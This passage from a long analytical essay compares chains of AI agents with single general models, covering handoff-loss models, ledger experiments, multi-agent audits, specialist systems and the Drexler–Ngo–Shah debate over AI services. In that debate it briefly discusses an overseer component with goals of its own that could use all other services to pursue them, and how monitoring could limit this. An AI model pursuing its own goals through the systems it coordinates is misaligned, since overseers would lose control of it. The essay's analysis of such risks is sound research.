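In this model, even a single agent that writes itself a summary and clears its context would count as a split system, with the same handoff loss. How often the context is reset and what survives the reset are what matter.

The crossover also depends on model quality. If a better model lost reliability at half the current rate as its context grew, and nothing else changed, $L^*$ would rise from 22 to 42 and the best turn would lengthen from about four and a half steps to about six. A division that improves results with this year's model could therefore worsen them with next year's.

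### How much the model leaves out

Anchan and Sen assume that steps fail independently. Real failures tend to cluster on hard cases, so their model underestimates how often the single agent succeeds. If half the ledgers are easy and half nearly impossible, the single agent will still finish the easy ones, but the model spreads the failures across all the ledgers.

They also assume that an agent never becomes more reliable as its context grows. This assumption fits bookkeeping, where old transactions are mostly clutter, but not work in which an agent learns as it goes. In Liu's games with hidden rules, agents did better when they kept their history, and a chain that passed short notes lost much of that gain.

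In the model, every handoff causes the same loss $h$, wherever it comes in the task and however many steps each agent takes. But a later note may have to cover more, and an agent with a longer turn may need more from it, so $h$ could rise with $m$. Finally, $h$ can't be negative, which means that apart from the benefit of a shorter context, a summary is never better than the full record. A summary that organised a messy record well might be an exception.

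Together, these assumptions make the formulas only a rough guide, though none is absurd. To use them, a designer has to measure how reliability falls as context grows and how much is lost at each handoff on the actual task.

### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release or reversal gave only the ID of a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. Padding brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

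In measurements of 17,000 steps, single agents got 2.7% wrong when the context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when it held between 36,000 and 45,000.

To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen had an agent process the first twelve transactions in each of 100 other ledgers. They then ran the next five twice, once with the same agent continuing and once with a new agent that started from a note of up to about 300 tokens. The continuing agent got 5.2% of the steps wrong and the new agent 2.0%. These figures leave out fees, which are a percentage of the balance and so come out wrong after any earlier mistake. However, the new agent had a much shorter context, which they expected to reduce its errors. After adding back that expected benefit, they put the handoff loss at 0.036.

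From these measurements, the model predicted that a chain with five transactions per agent would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. A further test compared the two on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. In the middle columns, a ledger counts as a success if every step except fees was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted / observed | Chain, predicted / observed | Final balance right, single agent / chain |
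|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The chain beat the single agent at all three depths, and the model's predictions were all within nine percentage points, which is good for a model with so few parts. But the chain still got nine out of ten of the longest ledgers wrong, so it was not fit for use.

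The test is weaker on the handoff loss than on the effect of context. The uncertainty range for the handoff loss runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data can't rule out that handoffs cause no loss. By my arithmetic, with a loss of 0.18, the same model would have predicted a win for the single agent at 20 transactions. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after they finished all the runs, although the inputs came only from single-agent and handoff runs.

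The shortest ledgers in the test had 20 transactions, far above the predicted crossover, so the test checked which arrangement does better on long tasks but not where the crossover occurs. It also covered only one model, one kind of task and one turn length.

The budgets were equal per step but not in total, because the notes were extra. At 20 transactions the chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, and at 100 it generated about the same number. Anyone who thinks the totals should be equal could fairly object to the shorter comparisons. But the single agent had to reread its growing context at every step, and at 100 transactions it processed ten times as much input as the chain.

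A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the effect of context depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave the model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of answers wrong without the extra text and 6.0% with the most. But the model was also told, at the top of the context, to put its answer on a specially marked final line, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was right in 47 of those 51 responses. A program that needed the marked line would therefore reject a quarter of the responses, even though a person reading them would see no reason to split the task.

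### Why a million handoffs need almost no loss

A chain of $L$ single-step agents has $L-1$ handoffs, so in Anchan and Sen's model its chance of success can't be higher than

$$e^{-(L-1)h},$$

even if every agent does its own step perfectly. With the ledger's loss of 0.02 per handoff, the limit is 14% for 100 steps and about two in a billion for 1,000. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, $h$ must be below 0.0000007, which is one fatal handoff in about 1.4 million.

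MAKER could meet this condition because, in this puzzle, the previous moves affect the next one only through the position of the disks. Each agent receives that full position as a short list giving the peg for each of the 20 disks. In terms of the data processing inequality, this message has as much information about the next move as the whole history does. The agents also vote on the new position together with the move, so both get the same check.

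Few long tasks have a complete state that fits in a few lines. A ledger comes close, but its agents needed the open holds and recent transactions as well as the balance. A patient's state has no complete description, and a doctor may later need a detail that seemed irrelevant when somebody wrote the summary. Splitting such a task into very small steps would multiply the chances of losing a detail like that.

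Voting has a similar limit, because copies of one model can share a mistake. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with samples that each fail 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between their failures. If a single shared cause explains the correlation, no number of votes can push the error rate below $0.12 \times 5.5\%$, or about 0.7%. Over a million steps, that would leave about 7,000 wrong moves. The Towers of Hanoi result therefore needed steps on which the model almost never prefers a wrong answer, as well as nearly perfect handoffs.

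### Expert divisions and automatic ones

Most practical systems handle tasks that fall between a short question and a million identical steps. Anchan and Sen draw on an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), which compared *self-consistency* with six frameworks that set up teams of agents automatically. Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It did better in almost every comparison, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the automatic teams were in effect also collecting several answers to the same question, but at greater expense.

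The exception was a task with long price tables and the transactions of several investors. The investors are independent, but each investor's transactions must be processed in order. An expert designed a system in which separate agents extract and calculate the figures for each investor, and ordinary code controls the order of work.

| Model | Self-consistency | Expert's division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
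| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 22.6 |

The improvement raised the cost for GPT-5 only from about \$478 to \$555. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on this task and cost roughly two to five times as much as self-consistency.

Anchan and Sen attribute GPT-5's gain to the shorter context for each investor. That probably explains much of the gain, but the expert also knew where to divide the problem, and the code ensured that the steps ran in the right order. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

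The model does offer a good explanation for GPT-4o's failure to improve. Splitting the work among agents removes the errors that come from a long context, but not the ones an agent would make anyway. If agents with fresh contexts get each step right 99% of the time, they complete all 20 steps of a task 82% of the time. At 90% accuracy per step, they complete all 20 only 12% of the time, however well the work is divided.

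Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, seem at first to have found the opposite pattern. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same and varied how the agents coordinated. According to Tran and Kiela's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the gains were mostly in weaker models or harder settings, and shrank or became losses as the underlying model improved. Anchan and Sen report gains on some families of tasks and losses of up to 70 per cent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

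I think the two findings are consistent, because splitting a task doesn't help a model that can't do the individual steps and helps little if the model can already do the whole task. It should help most in between, when an agent can do each step with a fresh context but fails when it has to do them all in one go. GPT-5 was in that range on the price tables, but a stronger model might not be. The range depends on the task, so you can't find it from a ranking of models by general ability.

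Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict when extra agents help, which explained 37% of the variation in results on data not used to fit it. The formula is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a trial run is a better guide than a general rule when designers can do one. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that even a team of two coding models did worse than one alone.

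### Specialists that leave the record in place

Some teams avoid losing information in a handoff by adding specialists' notes to the record instead of replacing it. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, MANANA, for children with epilepsy in Uganda. It predicts which combination of drugs the treating doctor prescribed at a visit, using the notes from that visit and earlier ones.

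A general model's choices already matched the doctors' fairly often. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning found that its mistakes came from Western prescribing habits that did not fit local practice. MANANA corrects these mistakes without retraining the model. One agent proposes three combinations of drugs, another compares them with the doctor's choice and suggests a lesson, and a third, called the Architect, decides which lessons to keep. The training set contained 50 patients.

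In one version, the lessons form a single list of rules. In the other, the Architect manages a small team of specialists, each of which looks for one kind of clinical sign in the patient's history. After each batch of cases, the Architect can add, rewrite or remove a specialist. It needs evidence from more than one visit to add or rewrite one, and its instructions set a target of at most five specialists. The agent that proposes the drugs sees the specialists' observations alongside the patient's history, so a poor observation may mislead it, but it can still read the original notes.

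This arrangement gives up one of the main benefits of splitting, because the deciding agent still has to read everything. It would suit a record short enough to read but easy to misread, and would do little for the longest ledgers. It also depends on the Architect recognising from the team's mistakes that a specialist is redundant or misleading.

MANANA agreed with doctors more often than direct prompting did in two separate groups of patients. The records of local prescriptions probably explain much of the improvement, since they gave the system information that the general model lacked, and Ao and colleagues' theorem allows for that kind of gain. The specialist version and the rule-list version both learn from those records, so the improvement over direct prompting is not evidence that specialists are better than a list of rules.

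Rajesh and colleagues also used the successive versions of the team to measure doubt. The system combines the predictions of several versions and gives more weight to those that did well on a separate set of patients. Its first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of visits in one group and 75% in the other. The match rate was 95% for the half of cases in which the system was most confident, and it could pass the rest to a specialist doctor. Agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that the treatment was right, but a chain that can identify the cases that need a person is useful even when it can't finish every case itself.

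## Why might large task divisions turn into general systems?

The comparisons between chains and single agents treated each division as fixed, but designers can redraw it. If a handoff loses too much, they can merge the components on either side. If they keep merging, a system of many specialists becomes a few broad components, and perhaps a single generalist. Several writers expect large divisions to merge in this way, for quite different reasons.

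A component can be general in what it knows or in what it does. Translation is one job, but translating a patent, a sermon and a court judgment well takes some knowledge of chemistry, religion and law. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in his review of Drexler's report that the report counts even superhuman translation as a service, because a translator delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources. So showing that components will need broad knowledge isn't enough to show that they will merge into one system that does every job.

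### Tasks that resist splitting

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is sympathetic to part of Drexler's view. He thinks AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he doubts that a system of services could compete with a unified system for long, and he uses the essay he was writing as one example.

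1. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on a wide range of background knowledge, and revise the impression as he wrote.
2. A divided system would have to split that understanding between services, or give it to one service that somehow works with another that writes.
3. He cannot see how anyone would design either arrangement.
4. So a system that people have divided into known jobs will do such tasks worse than one that learned to do them whole.

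Ngo objects to modules whose roles and interfaces people have to specify, or at least understand, because people don't know how the best cognitive structures work. He doesn't deny that a general system could have modules. He adds that if a service may do any useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one. His description of a division that emerged in training and that nobody would have designed fits a mixture of experts in which one expert closes brackets and another specializes in Iranian provinces.

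The best reply is to make the service bigger. "Write an essay assessing this report" can be a single service with a length limit and a deadline, which keeps the understanding and the writing together. Shah gave Ngo a similar answer, saying that a service can have broad understanding. The designer can still split off tasks whose results someone can grade separately, such as checking the quotations. But anyone who gives this reply concedes much of Ngo's point, since the essay service would need to know roughly as much as he does.

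### Services that need the same abilities

Ngo's next argument applies even if tasks do split.

1. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do.
2. Many AI services may also turn out to need similar faculties.
3. It is cheaper to build those faculties once than to build them separately into every service.
4. So developers will merge the services into one system, preferably one that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person does.

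The cost saving gives developers a reason to share the faculties, but they can do that without merging the services. A hospital's scan reader and prescription checker could start from the same trained model and still be two products with separate inputs, tests and permissions. To conclude that the services will merge, Ngo also has to assume that one system is cheaper or better once it is in use.

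Ngo suggests that fast learning could turn a collection of specialist services into a general system. If a system can learn a new task from a few examples, nobody needs to train or maintain a separate service for it. Drexler would call this metalearning and treat it as one more service. Ngo thinks it fits badly into a world of services, because a system that can learn any task on request is hard to distinguish from the general system that Drexler says nobody needs to build. This seems right for tasks that take moments to learn, but a task that requires weeks of data collection and testing, as a medical one usually does, still results in a separate product.

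### The component that combines the others

Suppose developers do build many capable, bounded services. Someone or something still has to combine them.

1. A collection of services can do an unfamiliar task only if something chooses the right ones and puts their work together.
2. Doing this for any task takes a broad understanding of the world, and the overseer has to keep working for as long as the plan lasts.
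3. So the collection needs a component that is general in both knowledge and role. If that component has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them.

Shah's main reply was that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had expected this, and said the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. Shah agreed that the central question is whether such tasks can be divided. He added that a system of services would be easier to monitor even if the overseer became dangerous, because people could see which services it called for each task and limit the information each one received.

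Dividing the overseer raises the same problem, since something has to combine its parts. This does no harm when ordinary code can do the combining, as in the expert's system for investors' transactions, where the order of work was known in advance. For an unfamiliar task, someone has to work out the order first, which takes the broad understanding Ngo described. Shah's reply is therefore convincing for routine combinations but largely unproven for new ones.

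Shah suggested AI services that would predict how disruptive a new technology will be. In the discussion below his review of Drexler, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that this task may need general reasoning. Dai said that there is little training data, that old data may not apply to new technologies and social situations, and that a narrow system would easily miss a novel consequence. A general reasoner might manage the task, but it could also replace many of the narrower services. Shah admitted that he couldn't explain how to build the service and was relying on the trend of AI doing steadily more complex tasks, one domain at a time.

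People might also combine the services themselves, as Drexler proposes, but Ngo expects efficiency to push people out of that role. He argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and the separate systems become one that makes decisions and acts on them. Shah thought people would keep control of important decisions for longer, because they are cautious and checking advice takes little time. He compared it to following a navigation app while making sure that it hasn't chosen a closed road. Ngo answered that people would then have the role of today's boards, while the AI acted as chief executive.

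That comparison supports Shah's view more than Ngo seems to think, because boards do sometimes dismiss chief executives. It also shows that little of the division would be left. A board that can only approve or refuse doesn't supply any part of the plan, so the AI would already be fitting the services together.

Ngo also argued from precedent that the only general intelligence we know of belongs to humans, who are unified individuals with open-ended goals. Shah preferred the precedent of earlier technologies, which mostly developed as many specialised products. Ngo replied that no earlier technology could do every human task, whether as one system or as many. Neither precedent is similar enough to AI to be strong evidence.

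### The record of end-to-end training

Shah doubts that services will stay competitive. In his review he argues that systems trained end to end, where that is possible, usually work better than systems with a structure that people designed. He cites computer vision and language processing, and thought in 2019 that robotics was going the same way. Structured systems tend to come first and need less computing power, so he expected a period of services, followed by a single general agent that would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

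Ootani's digit problem shows a similar order on a very small scale. The single network needed more examples than the divided pipeline, but it learned the task once it had them. If data and computing power keep growing, single networks should be able to learn more problems without dividing them.

The argument depends on developers being able to train end to end, which requires a score for the final result and enough examples of it. Language models had an ideal score, because every page of text contains the correct next word. The imaginary hospital has no such score, since nobody records in a usable form whether each patient got the right treatment in time. Where good scores exist only for the parts, developers will probably keep training them separately.

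In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objects that even the best machine-learning systems have plenty of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more. He is probably right, but Shah could accept this, because structure that forms inside one trained system doesn't give anyone separate services to inspect, buy or replace.

### What a specialist learns to ignore

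Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that a specialist can do its own task perfectly while missing a distinction that another task needs, and that a good enough generalist does not miss such distinctions.

Suppose every patient has kidneys that work well or poorly and a lung nodule that is growing or stable, and the four combinations are equally common. One task is to predict whether the doctor will reduce a drug dose, which happens for 90% of patients with poor kidneys and 10% of the others. Another is to predict whether the doctor will book an urgent scan, which happens for 90% of patients with growing nodules and 10% of the others.

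The dosing specialist needs no information about nodules, so it can treat growing and stable ones as the same. Dalla Riva calls this merging two states of the world. Merging them doesn't make its dosing worse, but on scans the best it can do is predict a 50% chance of a growing nodule for every patient.

Language models train on a loss that we can measure in bits, where a lower number means better predictions. A system that knows the state of the nodule still can't predict perfectly, and its average loss is

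$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

A system that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit. Of this, 0.53 bits is *excess loss*, which comes from merging states that must be kept separate for the task.

| System | What it can tell apart | Excess on dosing | Excess on scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing specialist | kidneys | 0 | 0.53 |
| Scan specialist | nodules | 0.53 | 0 |
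| Full generalist | kidneys and nodules | 0 | 0 |
| Limited generalist | kidneys, and nodules only in patients with poor kidneys | 0 | 0.27 |

The core of the theorem is that, for a given set of distinctions, the excess on an even mixture of tasks is the average of the excesses on the separate tasks. No excess can be negative, so the average is zero only if they are all zero. A generalist with no excess on the mixture therefore matches every specialist at that specialist's own task.

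For the specialists, Dalla Riva gives a lower limit on the damage. If a specialist merges states $w_1$ and $w_2$, which have probabilities $\pi(w_1)$ and $\pi(w_2)$, its excess on another task $s$ is

$$\Delta_s \ge \bigl(\pi(w_1)+\pi(w_2)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{JS}(P_{w_1},P_{w_2})\bigr].$$

Here $P_{w_1}$ and $P_{w_2}$ are the correct predictions in the two states. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a system loses by blending the two predictions into one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the situations in which task $s$ comes up. Half of the patients have poor kidneys, so merging the two kinds of nodule among them gives the dosing specialist an excess of at least $0.5 \times 0.53 \approx 0.27$ bits on scans. The rest of its excess comes from merging them among the other patients.

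Requiring the generalist to have no excess at all is demanding. The limited generalist in the table doesn't meet this condition, and it loses to the scan specialist on scans. A real model with limited capacity will be in the same position on some tasks, and the theorem doesn't predict how often. The theorem also assumes that each system makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has, and Dalla Riva says explicitly that it doesn't show what ordinary training will find.

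If a router sends every task to the right specialist, even a perfect generalist does no better than the team. In the example, nobody would ask the dosing specialist about scans. The generalist has an advantage when the router makes a mistake or when a task needs several distinctions at once. Suppose the urgent scan uses a dye that is risky for patients with poor kidneys. The two specialists can handle this together if the interface carries both facts. But if the choice also depends on an allergy that neither specialist's task involved, the team may have no component that detects it.

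Dalla Riva's experiments with very small language models suggest how such blindness arises. He trained models on program code and tested whether they predicted correctly nested brackets better than scrambled ones. A model whose training code had no brackets showed no sensitivity to the difference (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labelled any code as correct or scrambled, so the model learned the distinction simply from having broader training data.

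This kind of blindness affects narrowly trained specialists, but not agents that are copies of one general model with different instructions, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Dalla Riva shows that prompting can't add a distinction that the weights don't support or remove one that they do. The theorem doesn't cover models fine-tuned for each task, since their weights, and perhaps their distinctions, change from task to task.

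### Who sorts the inputs?

Philosophers of mind had a related dispute long before language-model routers existed. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the human mind consists almost entirely of modules, each for one kind of problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against this view in his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, partly with what people now call the input problem.

The hospital can serve as an analogy for the mind. The scan reader should receive only scans and the prescription checker only prescriptions, so some mechanism has to tell the two apart. If a single mechanism does this, it must handle both, which makes it less specialised than either component. If one mechanism recognises scans and another recognises prescriptions, something must still sort the inputs between them, and the same problem arises again. However many layers of sorting we add, the first must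 include a mechanism that accepts every input.

Fodor accepted that the regress can sometimes end harmlessly in the senses. Light goes to the eye and sound to the ear without anyone thinking about it. He directed his argument at modules for abstract subjects, such as one proposed for detecting people who cheat in social exchanges. No simple physical property marks a situation as a social exchange. Recognizing one takes thought, and Fodor asked what does that thinking if every module is narrow.

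The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett replied in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. Molecules in a cell drift in a shared pool, and each enzyme binds only to those that fit its shape, so the cell needs no dispatcher to deliver them. In the same way, modules could all have access to a common pool containing all kinds of information, each processing only the items in a format it accepts. The pool itself would not have to interpret the information. Others, such as Dan Sperber, have suggested that modules compete for inputs.

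This is a good answer to the regress, and software can copy it by letting every agent read a shared list of requests and take the ones it recognises. But the dosing programs for children also work like enzymes, and their age ranges left some children with two programs and others with none. A hospital can't leave a patient unattended the way a cell can leave a molecule floating. So a system without a dispatcher still needs a way to settle competing claims and something to take the requests that no agent claims.

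Fodor's argument also shows less than it may seem to, because a sorter can handle every kind of problem while knowing little about each. A hospital receptionist directs patients to every department but can't treat any of them. The need for a sorter pushes a system towards generality only when recognising the right specialist is nearly as hard as doing the specialist's work. This happens with the patient who has free gas under the diaphragm, because the sorter would have to interpret the X-ray before it could choose the right specialist.

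### Lumps in the economy

Hanson thinks Drexler and his critics are arguing about how lumpy tasks are. Both sides agree that it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside them. They disagree about whether efficiency will create big lumps, meaning services that cover so many tasks that splitting them would be very wasteful.

Hanson compares the worry that AI services will merge into large general systems to an old prediction about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to concentrate each industry in the hands of a monopolist, but most scholars now doubt that even unregulated firms would grow so large. Economists study the limits on a firm's size as a "make or buy" decision. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise,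 smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects similar limits for AI services, and he suggests that people who fear large systems should remove other things that favour large technology firms, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

Hanson's two reasons for making something in-house fit Ngo's essay well. Understanding and writing need constant coordination, and nobody could write a contract for "an overall impression of Drexler's ideas". A translation is much easier to specify and buy. Hanson's rule therefore predicts lumps of very different sizes and allows for large ones.

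The comparison between firms and AI systems is weaker where firms are limited by what people can do. A manager can supervise only so many staff, and a chemist needs years to learn accounting. An AI developer can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, almost for free. Some of what keeps firms small may therefore not apply to AI, though the need to check others' work probably does.

### When adjacent steps belong together

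Checking AI's work also takes time, which can make task divisions larger. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. A person can do step $i$ by hand in time $t_i^M$, or have AI attempt it and spend time $t_i^A$ per attempt on writing the prompt and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q_i$, and the person repeats the step until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is $t_i^A/q_i$.

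AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, with a check only at the end. This is a chain in a different sense from a chain of agents, since it doesn't matter how many models do the work. The whole run has to succeed, so the expected time for a chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ is

$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \, q_{\ell+1} \cdots q_r}.$$

In one of their examples there are three steps, which could be collecting data, analysing it and drafting a report.

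| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI, step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company looked at each step separately, it would give steps 1 and 2 to a person and step 3 to AI. We can use the formula to compare that plan with some others.

| Plan | Expected time |
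|---|---|
| Person does 1 and 2, AI does 3 | 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 |
| Person does 1, AI does 2 and 3 with one check | 25 + 14.8 = 39.8 |
| AI does 1 and 2 with one check, then 3 with another | 12.3 + 4.4 = 16.7 |
| AI does all three with one check | 15.6 |

The best plan is to use AI for all three steps, even though it fails at step 2 70% of the time. Using AI for only steps 2 and 3 would be worse than using it for step 3 alone, because the total would rise from 35.4 to 39.8. But step 2 lies between two steps that AI does reliably, and using AI for all three avoids the heavy work on step 1. The chain succeeds only about one time in four, which is acceptable here because each failure adds just 4 units of checking.

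The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, the company does best without AI, and the total time is 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.2.

These results depend on the checker catching every failure, and on a long chain taking no longer to check than its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues note that a little extra checking time for each step wouldn't change the mechanism. But if checking the full three-step chain took more than about 9 units instead of 4, using the chain would be worse than the original plan. In medicine, the final result may also look fine when an early step went wrong, as with a well-written treatment plan based on a misread scan.

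The model gives good reason to expect large blocks of work that no person checks partway through, but it doesn't specify what kind of system would do that work. Three specialists could carry out the three steps, as long as nobody stopped to check between them. Merging the steps removes the points where a person could inspect an intermediate result, which reduces safety even if every component stays narrow.

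Demirer and colleagues looked for such blocks in data on how people use Claude, matched to lists of the tasks in US occupations. Runs of adjacent AI tasks averaged only 1.45 tasks, but this was longer than chance would produce. After the researchers allowed for differences between occupations or types of task, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one immediately before or after it did. A language model had to guess the order of tasks within each occupation, but practitioners had recorded the order of steps in a separate catalogue of business processes. Runs there averaged only 1.16 steps, again longer than chance would produce. Processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used less AI, but the researchers couldn't detect this pattern across occupations. All of these findings are associations. The usage data were published in 2025, so the runs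 may be longer now.

The same framework shows why merging can stop. When the company divides tasks between workers, it pays each worker for every skill the job requires, for as long as the job takes. A broad job is expensive because most of the worker's skills are idle at any moment. A narrow job avoids this but adds time for handing the work over. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours respectively. A handover after the first task takes 3 hours, and one after the second takes half an hour.

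| Jobs | Cost if handovers were free | Cost with handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 9 | 18.5 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Task 1 separate, 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One job | 30 | 30 |

In the cheapest arrangement, the first worker needs a total skill of 4 for 3.5 hours, which costs 14, and the second needs a skill of 2 for 2 hours, which costs 4. Merging two of the jobs is worthwhile because the handover after task 1 is slow, but merging all three is by far the most expensive choice. Better AI could move the boundaries either way, because it can reduce both the skill a job requires and the time a handover takes. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader.

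Large AI models have idle skills too. A company that uses one to sort invoices pays to run a system that can also answer questions about organic chemistry and medieval history.

### Specialists on a shared base

That running cost is central to Matthew Barnett's 2023 objection that Drexler had left out foundation models. He took Drexler's 2019 report to suggest that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks, so that automation would spread gradually. He considered this extremely wasteful once good performance requires a very large training run.

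Barnett gave an example with invented prices. If every task costs \$1 trillion to automate from scratch, 100 tasks cost \$100 trillion. If a general model costs \$999 billion and each adaptation costs \$1 billion, the first task costs \$1 trillion, but all 100 cost about \$1.1 trillion. Progress would look slow until the general model existed and then very fast. Barnett described this as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

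Barnett still expected specialised services, because general models cost more to run. A company could adapt a general model to one task and then compress it as far as the task allows. Translation might tolerate a lot of compression, while an AI that runs a company might benefit from being as general as possible. He also expected that only a few firms could afford the best base models. Most services would be built on one of those models, so a flaw in a base model could reappear in services throughout the economy.

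This supports Ngo's claim that shared abilities are worth building once, but not his step from shared abilities to a single system, since thousands of separate services can use the same base model. Drexler was right that AI would reach people as many bounded services, but the general ability came before most of those services and didn't come from combining them. Hanson's lumps also appeared, but in the base model rather than the services. Companies now face a version of the make-or-buy decision in which they buy the base model and adapt it themselves.

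Specialist services built on general models offer little reassurance to anyone who wanted narrow systems because they are easier to limit. Such a service has a narrow job, but it may keep much of the base model's knowledge, and experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to remove everything except one skill. The service's limits then depend more on its instructions, permissions and tests than on what it is able to do.

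The specialised layer could also shrink. Suppose it costs \$20,000 to adapt and test a small model for some task, and that each request then costs 0.2 cents instead of 1 cent with the general model. The adaptation pays for itself after 2.5 million requests. Only common tasks will reach that number, so a company would build specialists for those and send everything else to the general model. If both running costs fell to a tenth, the adaptation would need 25 million requests to break even. Cheaper computing therefore moves tasks back to the general model, unless people respond to the lower prices by making at least ten times as many requests.

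## Have general models displaced specialist ones?

That calculation assumed that the small model and the general one do the task equally well. Usually one is better, and in several fields it is now the general model.

The word "specialist" covers very different systems in these comparisons. A weather model may be trained only on weather records. A system for programming contests is usually a general language model with extra training on contest problems, and a system that proves theorems may be a general model with access to a proof checker. Developers also rarely give the general and specialist systems the same data and computing power, so one may do better only because it had more of them.

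### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist with the general models that came before and after it. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training the general model o1 further on programming problems and giving it a contest strategy designed by people. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. The later general model, o3, had no such strategy. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the website Codeforces.

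| System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from choosing among programs rather than from the extra training. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

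At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so it often wrote a good program but failed to select it. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions. During training, it had learned to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers.

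The comparison favours o3, which had much more training computation and newer data. OpenAI still used a simple hand-made rule for o3, generating 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation. The result shows that a better general model can outweigh a clever strategy, but the strategy might still improve o3's results.

Other developers still specialise. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes reaching the gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by generating many programs and grouping and ranking them much as o1-ioi did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes both a model and an answering method built specifically for IOI 2026. I think specialisation here is mostly a way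 for a weaker model to catch up.

### A finance model from 2023

BloombergGPT was a more thorough specialist, because Bloomberg trained it from scratch. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text was financial, including documents that few other developers had. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of conversational questions about financial reports, while BloombergGPT correctly answered 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations.

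OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, but it almost certainly used far more computation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much financial data helps when two models are otherwise equal, though this hardly mattered to a bank choosing between the two in 2023.

### Mathematics in 2026

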